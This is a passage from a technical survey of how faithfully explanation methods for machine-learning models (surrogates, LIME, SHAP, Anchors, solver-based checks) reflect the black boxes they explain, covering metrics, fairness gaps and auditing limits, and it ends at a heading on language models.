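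Rudin gives COMPAS as a real case where an explanation may rely on a feature the model doesn't use. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can predict the outputs of a model that doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. This can't be confirmed because COMPAS is secret, but the possibility means that ProPublica's model could not establish whether COMPAS depends on race.

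### Comparing the features behind the outputs

Messalas and colleagues test internal fidelity by explaining both models. As Dembinsky and colleagues describe the test, one runs an attribution method such as SHAP on the black box f and the surrogate g for the same N inputs, and takes the average overlap of their k most important features:

overlap = (1/N) Σ |T_f(x) ∩ T_g(x)| / k,

where T_f(x) and T_g(x) are the two sets of top features. With k = 2, the bank's black box has income and debt at the top, and its surrogate has taxable income and debt. Their overlap is 0.5 despite perfect agreement in outputs. Two random pairs from three features would overlap by 0.67 on average, so a score needs comparing with chance.

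A high overlap does not guarantee that a surrogate matches the black box either. A surrogate that reverses every decision gets a perfect score because it relies on the same features. The score also depends on the attribution method. Some versions of SHAP fill in missing features according to the correlations in the data. They give income and taxable income equal credit whichever one a model uses, so they would not detect that a surrogate uses one while the black box uses the other.

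Amparore and colleagues compare the counterfactuals that each model produces, which can reveal differences even when the outputs match. The black box and the rule "approve when income exceeds debt" both approve an applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2. But the nearest rejection is at an income of 9 for the black box, and at an income of 5 and a debt of 5 for the rule.

### Rudin's argument

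Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", and that people therefore cannot trust them. The argument has five steps:

1. A surrogate that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary.
2. If the black box is necessary, the surrogate must disagree with it somewhere.
3. People cannot know for certain whether the surrogate is correct in a given case.
4. They therefore cannot trust the surrogate as an explanation.
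5. Without a trustworthy explanation, they cannot trust the black box.

Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, and so gives a wrong explanation one time in ten. If the errors are independent, someone who reads ten of its explanations has a 65% chance of seeing at least one wrong one.

**A perfect surrogate would replace the black box.** Rudin accepts that a simpler equivalent model may exist, and adds that the original would then count as interpretable. But somebody has to find the simpler model first. The bank's black box could be a neural network with thousands of weights that nobody understands. An analyst might then discover that the rule "approve when income exceeds debt, apart from four exceptions" matches it on every input. The rule would be a perfect explanation, and would be useful even if the bank kept the network. Rudin could answer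 that the bank should switch to the rule, and that for most real models nobody could check every input to confirm the match.

The step also assumes that an explanation covers every input. "Reject if income does not exceed debt" is sound, but it can't replace the black box because it does not cover the other applicants. An explanation of a necessary black box can therefore be sound, but only if it is incomplete. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they make no sense. In one example, the highlighted regions of a photograph look essentially the same whether they are meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

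People can detect when the surrogate's output is wrong by querying both models. A rejected applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 2 already knows the black box's decision, so they can see that the rule "approve when income exceeds debt" is wrong about them. The bank could also withhold the rule whenever the two models' outputs differ, which would raise the rule's soundness from 0.96 to 1 and lower its completeness from 1 to 0.96.

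Rudin's side can reasonably answer that the four applicants who would get no explanation are the ones who need it most. It can also point out that matching outputs do not mean the explanation is right, as the surrogate with taxable income shows. Rudin's figure of 90% correct explanations is generous, because some of the explanations that match may give the wrong reasons.

Whether people can trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong depends on how often it is wrong and what they use it for. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that people cannot trust an explanation that differs from the black box "often enough". An engineer looking for faults can follow a false lead and then try another, but a defendant may not get a second chance if the explanation is wrong.

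**Distrust of the explanation carries over to the black box.** This step is the weakest, because a bank can compare its black box's predictions with actual repayments without explaining any of them, and a bad surrogate is no evidence that those predictions are bad. But accuracy in tests is not all that matters in court. Rudin points out that COMPAS requires so many entries that a 1% error rate per entry would put a mistake in more than half of the forms. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and many may not know this. A judge could see the omission in a readable model.

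Rudin's argument is a good reason to prefer a readable model where one is accurate enough, but it does not show that a surrogate is worthless when the black box will stay in use. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations in that case. "The bank approves most people whose income exceeds their debt" is a true summary that implies nothing about how the bank decides.

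### When a false description is good enough

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, challenges Rudin's argument by pointing out that scientists often use descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Leaving them out makes it clear that they do not matter there. Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

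On the theory that Sullivan applies, a simplification is legitimate if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan turns this into possible tests for explanations:

- The map rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box for every input.
- The elimination rule requires the black box's decision to stay the same when one removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
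- A probabilistic version requires either rule to hold with a probability above some threshold.

The surrogate with taxable income passes the map rule on all recorded applicants but fails the elimination rule, because it leaves out income, and reducing an approved applicant's income to 1 makes the black box reject them. "Approve when income exceeds debt" fails the map rule because it gives four applicants the wrong output. It passes the elimination rule because it leaves out only taxable income, which the black box does not use. Sullivan concludes that an explanation may have to pass both rules.

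This is only a partial defence of current methods. Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP risk failing, because they match the black box imperfectly and adversaries have hidden the most important feature from both. Counterfactuals can fail too, even though each one is true of the black box. If gender was the main reason for an applicant's rejection, advice about paying off debt could be valid and still hide that reason.

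Another difference favours Rudin. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law fails and use other equations there, but a loan applicant usually does not know where a surrogate is unreliable unless the bank explains its limits.

### Explanation methods on models with known workings

Disagreement between a surrogate and its black box is different from disagreement between two explanation methods. Two surrogates could match every past decision even though one uses income and the other uses taxable income. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong. To find out which explanation is right, researchers test the methods on models simple enough to read.

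Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained decision trees on six tabular datasets. For each input, they took the features on its path through the tree as the true ones and compared them with the top features from LIME and SHAP, averaged over ten explanations. Recall was the share of true features that the explanation included, and precision was the share of the explanation's features that were true. (This precision concerns features, unlike the precision of a rule.)

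LIME's recall ranged from 0.76 to 1.00 and SHAP's from 0.82 to 0.99. Precision was between 0.82 and 1.00. These figures overstate how well both methods did, because the researchers measured recall on a long list of features and precision on a shorter one. When they used the same list for both, the combined F1 score on the Adult census data was 0.60 for LIME and 0.77 for SHAP.

They also used the trees to try out a test intended for black boxes. The test changes the values of the important features, either within the range that the explanation treats as relevant, where the output should stay the same, or just outside it, where the output should change. On all three datasets with numerical outputs, the output never changed, so both methods got a perfect score on the first half of the test and zero on the second. It is odd that altering most of the features had no effect, since one of these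 trees had 343 branching points for 354 training cases. The procedure may have been faulty.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested whether explanations give the right contribution amounts as well as the right features. They used models whose output is a sum of separate parts, such as a function of age plus a function of income, so the true contribution of each part is known. When two features interact within one part, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them, so the researchers compared the part's true contribution with the sum of the contributions the explanation gave the two features.

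The table shows their results for additive models trained on real data. The error is the cosine distance between the true and reported contributions, which is 0 if the reported contributions are in exactly the right proportions.

| Data | Type of additive model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Smooth curves | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural networks | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
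| COMPAS | Smooth curves | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural networks | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit data | Smooth curves | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit data | Neural networks | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

SHAP does well largely because of the arithmetic. When a model is a sum of separate parts, SHAP credits each part with its value for this input minus its average value. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so an exact calculation would have no error. The comparison is much less favourable to LIME. If one part is x² and x is 3, the true contribution is 9. A local linear model with exactly the right slope has a coefficient of 6, which the comparison multiplies by x to get 18. LIME can therefore describe the model correctly near the input and still score badly.

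On 2,000 artificial formulas, every method's errors grew with the number of features and interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer infer that methods that struggle with additive models should not be expected to do well on real black boxes, which usually have more interactions. But Velmurugan and colleagues warn that a good result on a simple model does not imply a good result on a complex one.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods that best predicted a model's output gave the most faithful contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the model. Each correlation is based on only four or five methods, so it is very uncertain. An explanation can match the output even when its contributions are wrong. For example, if the true contributions are 5 and 1, an explanation that reports 1 and 5 still adds up to the right output.

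DFKI's catalogue suggests extending this kind of test from attributions to example-based explanations and explanations in ordinary language.

### Do the metrics recognise a correct explanation?

Researchers can also use known models to test the fidelity metrics themselves. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on images of circles, squares and crosses. They explained each output by highlighting the pixels on its path through the tree, and treated these explanations as perfect. They applied four metrics that measure whether altering parts of an image changes the output as the explanation implies. Each experiment used 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing.

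| Metric | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to altered images that look unlike anything in the training data. A black patch looks out of place on a textured background, though not on a black one.

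However, the explanations may not have deserved perfect scores. The path shows which pixels the tree checked, but the researchers weighted those pixels by how much they had helped to separate the training cases, which may not match how much changing a pixel affects the output for a particular image. If the tree checks that a pixel is black and it already is, blacking it out changes nothing. Region Perturbation has a further problem, because it measures how much the output changes when the most important regions are removed, and a correct explanation doesn't guarantee a change of any particular size. The drop from 0.79 to 0.30 is better evidence against the metrics than the failure to reach 1, although the two experiments also used different trees.

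### Circular evaluation

A metric can favour an explanation method because the two rest on the same definition. Rawal and colleagues show this for metrics that use the explanation's weights as the coefficients of a linear function and compare that function with the black box on artificial inputs around x. For any such metric, one can define an explanation as the weights that score best, and by definition no other method will score higher. If the artificial inputs come from random noise and the metric squares the errors, the best-scoring weights are essentially those of LIME. As the noise shrinks, they become the gradient. If the inputs instead swap some features for their averages and are weighted in the right way, the best-scoring weights are the SHAP values.

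On the loan grid, two explanation methods can differ and each do best by its own criterion. For the applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2, one explanation is the linear function that best fits the nine nearest applicants. The other credits each feature with the change in output from removing it by setting it to 1.

| Explanation | Income | Debt | Squared error on the nine applicants | Error in predicting the effect of removing income |
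|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best local fit | −0.33 per step | +0.17 per step | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| Removal | +1 in total | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

(To score the second explanation on the nine applicants, we spread its credit for income evenly over the seven steps from 1 to 8.) The explanations disagree on whether income helped this applicant, and each has a lower error than the other on the quantity that defines it. Neither score can determine which explanation the applicant should get, because that depends on whether they want to know about a small pay rise or about having hardly any income.

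Measuring a surrogate's disagreement with the black box on new inputs is a fair test of whether the fitting worked, even when the surrogate was fitted to minimise that disagreement. Accuracy on new cases is a fair test of a classifier trained for accuracy in the same way. But the score is not independent evidence that one method is better than another, or that the surrogate gives the right reasons for the black box's outputs.

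### AXE

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a metric for explanations that rank features. They want a metric to disregard inputs unlike the data and to allow explanations to differ between inputs and between models.

They argue that common benchmarks for linear models do not allow for such differences, because they compare every explanation with the model's coefficients and often consider only ranks and signs. When only ranks and signs count, an explanation that gives both features positive weights, with the first larger, gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. This objection does not apply to Carmichael and Scheirer's test, where the true contributions vary with both the input and the model.

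Their other targets are PGI and PGU, which measure how much the output changes when one adds noise to the most or least important features. PGU is close to Sullivan's elimination rule, but both metrics depend on artificial inputs. AXE uses only real ones:

1. Take the n features with the largest weights in the explanation, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features alone.
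3. Predict the black box's output for the input from its outputs for those cases.
4. Repeat this for every input and report the share of correct predictions.

A good explanation, on this view, picks out features that help people predict the black box.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. They used ten models that decided real cases by gender or race but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that an irrelevant feature appeared important. They then compared the scores of accurate explanations, which ranked gender or race first, with those of false explanations, which ranked the irrelevant feature first. AXE scored the accurate explanations higher for all ten models, while PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven. On one model of German credit decisions, AXE gave the accurate explanations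 1.00 and the false ones 0.68, while PGI gave them 0.03 and 0.15.

This is good evidence that AXE resists an attack that exploits artificial inputs, though the test suits AXE well because a single feature determined every real decision. The published algorithm also doesn't exclude the input itself from the search for neighbours, so with k = 1 and no ties, every explanation would get a perfect score. Because AXE ignores signs, it can't show whether a high body mass index counted for or against diabetes, which was one of the disagreements between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. AXE gave SHAP's explanation a score of 1.0 and Integrated Gradients' a score of 0.8, but with k = 5 this is a difference of one neighbour.

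AXE also cannot detect the mistake in the surrogate that uses taxable income. Taxable income equals income in all the bank's records, so both features pick out the same neighbours and get the same score. Telling them apart requires a query in which the two differ, and AXE makes no such queries.

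## Inputs that the check does not reach

A test on a sample of inputs measures agreement only for the distribution the sample came from. The four applicants whom the one-line rule gets wrong make up 4% of the loan grid. If an auditor draws 50 applicants from the grid, with every cell equally likely on each draw, the chance of missing all four is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13%. Suppose, though, that people like these make up only 0.4% of the bank's real applicants. An auditor who draws 50 real applicants at random has a 0.996⁵⁰, or 82%, chance of missing all such people and reporting perfect agreement.

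### What a clean sample can establish

Perfect agreement on a sample still limits how high the disagreement rate δ can be. The chance that n independent draws contain no disagreement is (1 − δ)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5% for some δ, a clean sample is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper bound is therefore the δ that solves

(1 − δ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − δ) = −3.00. For small δ, ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ, so the bound is about 3/n. This is 6% after 50 draws with no disagreement and 0.1% after 3,000. A single disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

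The bound fails if the developer used the same draws to choose the surrogate. Suppose a developer tests 100 surrogates on 50 draws, and each surrogate disagrees with the black box on 6% of inputs. Each has a 4.5% chance of agreeing with the black box on all 50 draws, so on average four or five of them will look perfect.

The check also fails when the population shifts. Suppose the bank finds no disagreement among 3,000 of last year's applicants, then advertises to wealthy customers. The corner of the grid where the two models disagree grows from 0.05% of applicants to 20%, so the disagreement rate is now 20%, although neither model has changed and the bound of 0.1% was correct for last year.

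If the mix of applicants shifts but no kind of applicant becomes more than w times as common, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of w, and the bound becomes 3w/n. With 3,000 draws without a disagreement and w = 10, the bound is 1%. In the example, w is 400, which gives a nearly useless bound of 40%. A bank can rarely know w in advance, and no finite w covers a kind of applicant who never applied before.

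A model may also behave differently on artificial test inputs than on real ones, so an explanation that matches the model on a sample of one kind may not match it on the other.

### Gaps between groups

Even when the population stays the same, high average agreement can hide poor agreement for a group within it. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants on the loan grid are over 60, and these 20 include all four exceptions. The one-line rule agrees with the black box on 96% of all applicants, but on only 80% of those over 60.

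Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure such gaps in two ways. The maximum gap from the average is

max (F − Fⱼ), taken over the groups j,

where F is the fidelity for everyone and Fⱼ is the fidelity for group j. On the grid it is 16 percentage points. The mean gap between groups is the average difference over all pairs of groups, which here is 20 points.

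A fidelity gap can make a lender look fairer or less fair than it is. Suppose the black box approves 8 of the 20 older applicants (40%) and 33 of the other 80 (41%). The one-line rule also approves the four exceptions, so it approves 12 of the 20 older applicants (60%), and anyone who trusts it will think the bank favours them. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the difference in approval rates between two groups under the surrogate, minus the same difference under the black box, equals the difference between the groups' averages of g − f.

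They trained black boxes on four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP, a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per feature) and a small decision tree. The table gives the mean gap between groups, in percentage points of agreement, when the black box was a neural network.

| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
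| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For one racial group in the bar exam data, LIME's agreement with the network was 21.4 points below the average. When the black box was a logistic regression, no mean gap exceeded 4.5 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions then add up to the black box's output for everyone. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people usually do to keep an explanation short.

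The group with the worse explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's agreement for that group was 6.9 points below the average, about a third of the 20.6-point gap between the groups. With two groups, that fraction equals the population share of the group with the better explanations. The group with the worse explanations therefore made up about two thirds of the people, and the larger group in this dataset is men.

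The remedies that Balagopalan and colleagues tried helped only sometimes. For LIME, they fitted each linear model twice, the second time giving more weight to the inputs the first model got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one or two points remained. For decision trees, they repeated cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This made no significant difference on most datasets, and on the intensive care data it widened the gap for a logistic regression.

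They also changed the black box by training the networks to give more equal predictions across groups. The tree's gap then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 on the bar exam data and from 2 points to 1 on the intensive care data. But this training can make the black box worse. To bring the difference in predicted pass rates close to one point, the network had to predict that more than 99% of students would pass, and any surrogate can copy a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer.

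Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods for gaps between the sexes or racial groups, using German credit records, student grades and COMPAS data. One of their measures, a version of PGU, adds slight noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and averages the change in the predicted probability. This average differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons (30.6%), and seven of those 11 involved neural networks. Across all their measures, which also cover properties such as stability and length, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) showed significant differences.

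Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 162, so some of these gaps are probably real. But the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because each comparison uses five random splits of the same data. Noise can also move predictions further for one group because more of its members are near the decision boundary, even if their explanations are just as good.

Measuring fidelity by group helps only if someone chooses the right groups. The exceptions on the loan grid are applicants with high incomes and tiny debts, and an auditor who compares men with women may miss them.

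### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Some methods check a rule against every possible input without testing each one separately. They require a complete mathematical description of the model, so someone who can only send it queries cannot use them. The checker writes the model as a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The solver looks for an input that meets the rule but for which the model's output differs from the rule's prediction.

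On the loan grid, a counterexample to the rule "debt of at least 9, reject" needs a debt of at least 9, an income greater than the debt, and an income of at most 10. The first two conditions require an income of at least 10, so the income must be 10 and the debt 9. The solver finds this exception, the only one, without trying the other 19 applicants whom the rule covers. If the rule also requires an income of at most 9, the conditions contradict each other, which proves that no exception exists.

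Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees for each class and predict the class with the highest total. Their formula has a yes-or-no variable for each test in the trees, and each path through a tree fixes that tree's score.

In one example, a small model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian, mainly because it has no tail. The solver-based method repaired the rule to cover only animals with a backbone and a tail but no feathers, milk, fins or legs. The model classifies all such animals as reptiles, whatever their other features.

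To find such a rule, the method starts with all the input's features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the solver finds no counterexample after a feature is freed, that feature stays free. For the rejected applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 5, freeing the debt changes nothing, because an income of 1 never exceeds any debt. Freeing the income as well would allow approvals, so the explanation is "income of 1, reject". The method calls the solver once per feature.

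Ignatiev and colleagues then checked explanations from LIME and Anchors for every distinct case in five datasets. LIME does not produce rules, so they used its most important features as a rule's conditions. The table shows how many explanations had at least one counterexample, and the average lengths of Anchors' rules and the exact rules.

| Data | LIME | Anchors | Features in Anchors' rule | Features in exact rule |
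|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These percentages make the rules look worse than they are, because a rule that is right about a million inputs and wrong about one counts as a failure. Anchors is also only designed to reach 95% precision, and the solver can choose any combination of feature values, including one that no real person could have. Still, the results show that readers should not assume that such a rule always holds. Exact rules always hold, but they can be longer, as the last column shows. On the German credit data, they were four times as long as those from Anchors.

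For these models, which had 50 trees per class, the check took an average of 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on four datasets and 1.3 seconds on the German credit data. On that dataset, repairing a rule took about 8 seconds, and finding the shortest exact rule took about a minute.

### Counting the exceptions

One counterexample does not show whether a rule has a single exception or millions. Model counting can estimate the number. (In logic, a "model" is a set of values that satisfies a formula.) If every possible input has equal weight, the rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that are not exceptions. Exact counting is infeasible for most realistic machine-learning models, so programs add random conditions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining exceptions, until few enough are left to list. If 50 exceptions remain after 20 such conditions, the estimate is 50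 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million.

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) used model counting to check the precision that Anchors reports for its rules. The black boxes were small neural networks whose weights were all 1 or −1, which makes them easier to write as formulas. Even so, the formula for the census network had about 50,000 variables. For 300 inputs from each dataset, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The precision calculated by model counting was lower by an average of 0.13 on the lending data, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.34 on census income.

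Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors can be unrealistically optimistic, but their figure and the Anchors figure measure different things. Their count gives every combination of feature values equal weight, while Anchors fills in the features outside the rule from real records. When they counted only inputs that shared at least half of those features with the original, the gap on the census data fell from 0.34 to 0.20. A rule can hold for 99% of plausible people but only 65% of all combinations. Which figure matters depends on whether the implausible combinations could occur.

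The counting program guarantees only that its estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with 80% confidence. In practice, its errors are around 4%.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces conflicts like these to differences in how people read an explanation's claim, which tests they consider relevant to it, and how they combine the results. Anchors and the model counter test a rule on different inputs. The solver and the model counter can use the same inputs but combine the results differently, since the solver rejects a rule for one exception and the counter reports the share of inputs on which the rule holds. If an applicant is told "anyone with your debt gets rejected", one exception refutes the claim, but testing "almost anyone" requires a share measured over a stated population.

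### Sampling from a chosen part of the input space

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIME, a tool that needs only query access to the black box. The user describes part of the input space with a logical condition, such as "men without a college degree", and a sampling program draws almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy it. Like LIME, CLIME fits a linear surrogate to the black box's outputs on these samples. It also estimates the agreement between the surrogate and the black box over all inputs that satisfy the condition.

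The estimate comes with a guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability α, and the estimate ρ̂ of the true agreement ρ satisfies

P((1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ) ≥ 1 − α.

Estimating ρ precisely would take a great many samples if agreement were low, so CLIME first tests whether ρ reaches a threshold and stops early if it does not. By its formula, about 460 samples are enough to tell agreement below 0.7 from agreement above 0.9 with a 5% risk of error, regardless of how many inputs satisfy the condition. In tests on the formulas from the study of Anchors, this approach was on average 7.5 times as fast as model counting.

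CLIME can also help a user find where a surrogate works. For random forests trained on census data, average agreement was only 0.68 among men without a college degree. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues narrowed the condition to those with no recorded capital gains or losses. On the loan grid, the one-line rule's agreement rises from 96% to 100% if we count only applicants with a debt of at least 3.

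In both cases the improvement comes from leaving people out. The men with capital gains and the four exceptions still have no good explanation. If the forest predicts a low income for nearly every man without a degree or capital gains, high agreement within that narrow condition may also be as trivial as that of the surrogate that always predicted "not fraud".

Restricting the condition did improve the explanations in another way. For bank customers with no previous contact, unconstrained explanations often gave weight to the outcome of the previous contact, which is the same for all of these customers. The constrained explanations never included such features.

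### How far exact checks scale

A guarantee based on a random sample still allows a few exceptions, and ruling them all out can take an impractical number of queries. A model with 20 features that take ten values each has 10²⁰ possible inputs. Checking them all at a billion queries per second would take about 3,200 years.

Solvers avoid checking every input individually by discarding large groups of inputs at once, but no known method is fast in every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that the underlying question for neural networks is NP-complete, so an efficient general method for it would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. Counting the exceptions to an explanation is even harder than finding out whether one exists.

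Exact explanations are most practical for tree-based models. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), solvers can now find them efficiently for random forests and boosted trees.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains a neural network by reasoning about a smaller one, built so that any set of features sufficient to fix its output is also sufficient to fix the original's. The set may contain features that the original does not need, so the method gradually refines the small network to shorten the explanation. A proof about an ordinary surrogate, by contrast, need not hold for the black box.

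*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds instead. For an image, it calculates the most that each pixel could shift the scores towards a rival class. Suppose the predicted class leads every rival by at least 2 points, and each of three pixels can reduce the lead by at most 0.5. The method can then ignore all three pixels at once, because together they can reduce the lead by at most 1.5, which is too little to overturn the prediction. Checking each pixel separately would not be enough, since two pixels that are harmless alone may change the prediction together.

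The table compares FAME with VERIX+, the best earlier method, on networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. It gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time to find the explanation on a laptop-class processor.

| Network | VERIX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s |
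| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues also produced explanations for a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, which they believe are the first formal explanations of such a complex network. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so the method keeps more pixels than it needs. Exact methods remain impractical for networks of that size.

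These guarantees cover only small changes to one image. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if the listed pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most 0.05 for the digits or 0.01 for the signs, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. The guarantees do not cover another photograph of the same sign. A list of 322 pixels is also hard to understand as a reason. Within these limits, though, the explanation is perfectly sound, so researchers in this field compare explanations by length instead of fidelity.

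### When the auditor cannot choose the inputs

An applicants' association or a regulator often has neither the model's formula nor the right to send it queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg asked how much such an auditor can learn from a random sample of cases, together with the decision and the local explanation that each person received. An explanation for x consists of a region Rₓ and a simple classifier gₓ that should match the black box there. Its local loss is

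L(x) = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ).

The auditor wants to know what share of people received a bad explanation, meaning one whose local loss is at least some threshold γ.

The difficulty depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. To see ten people in that region, the auditor needs about 10/λ cases, which is 1,000 if the region covers 1% of the population and ten billion if it covers one person in a billion.

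An auditor cannot determine the share of bad explanations by combining weak evidence from many regions. Suppose the auditor sees only one test case per region, and 10% of these cases contradict the explanation. Every explanation could have a local loss of 10%, or half could have a loss of zero and the other half a loss of 20%. The evidence would look the same, but with γ at 15%, no explanations are bad in the first situation and 50% are bad in the second.

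Two cases per region would separate these situations, because both cases would contradict the explanation 1% of the time in the first and 2% in the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct situations that still look identical with more cases per region. They prove that for every auditing method there is a black box and a set of explanations for which it needs roughly 1/λ cases. They also give a method whose requirement, apart from logarithmic factors, is

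1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share. With λ at 1% and both γ and ε₁ at 10%, the second term is already a million.

Sometimes an explanation can be accurate only in a small region. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the black box gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. If a linear classifier is used to explain a point on the outer sphere inside a ball, either the classifier is wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one case in a billion.

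Several of the assumptions could be relaxed:

- **The data are continuous.** The proof excludes populations in which particular inputs have a positive probability. On the loan grid, every applicant type does, and an auditor needs about 520 random applicants on average to see all 100 types.
- **The auditor wants the share of bad explanations.** The average local loss is easier to estimate. If the regions don't overlap and each covers a millionth of the population, 10,000 cases contain about 50 pairs that share a region. If no pair contradicts its explanation, the rule of 3/n limits the average loss to roughly 6%. The drawback is that an average cannot separate many mediocre explanations from a few terrible ones.
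- **The black box and explanations can be anything.** The lower bound holds for the worst case. An auditor who knows that the black box is simple may need fewer cases.
- **The auditor cannot send queries.** With queries, sixty matching outputs on made-up inputs bound the local loss of one explanation at 5%, however small its region, provided those inputs resemble the people who would really fall in it.

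Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think more access is the only solution in high dimensions, and suggest appointing an independent auditor who might see the model's parameters or even its training data. They also stress that low local loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because a company could choose accurate explanations that mislead in other ways.

Query access may matter more than access to the weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, the language model auditor chose its own queries. Its surrogates for two neural networks had an average R² of 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 when it could also read the networks' weights. Two networks are not much evidence, and an auditor still needs the weights to prove that a rule has no exceptions, because a solver cannot work without them.

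## Surrogates for language models

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so counting mismatches between a surrogate's text and the model's would overstate their disagreement. Researchers who can only send the model prompts therefore measure how far apart the answers are in meaning. Those with access to the model's weights can also replace some of its internal parts with more readable ones, or translate its internal activity into words.

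### Removing words from a prompt

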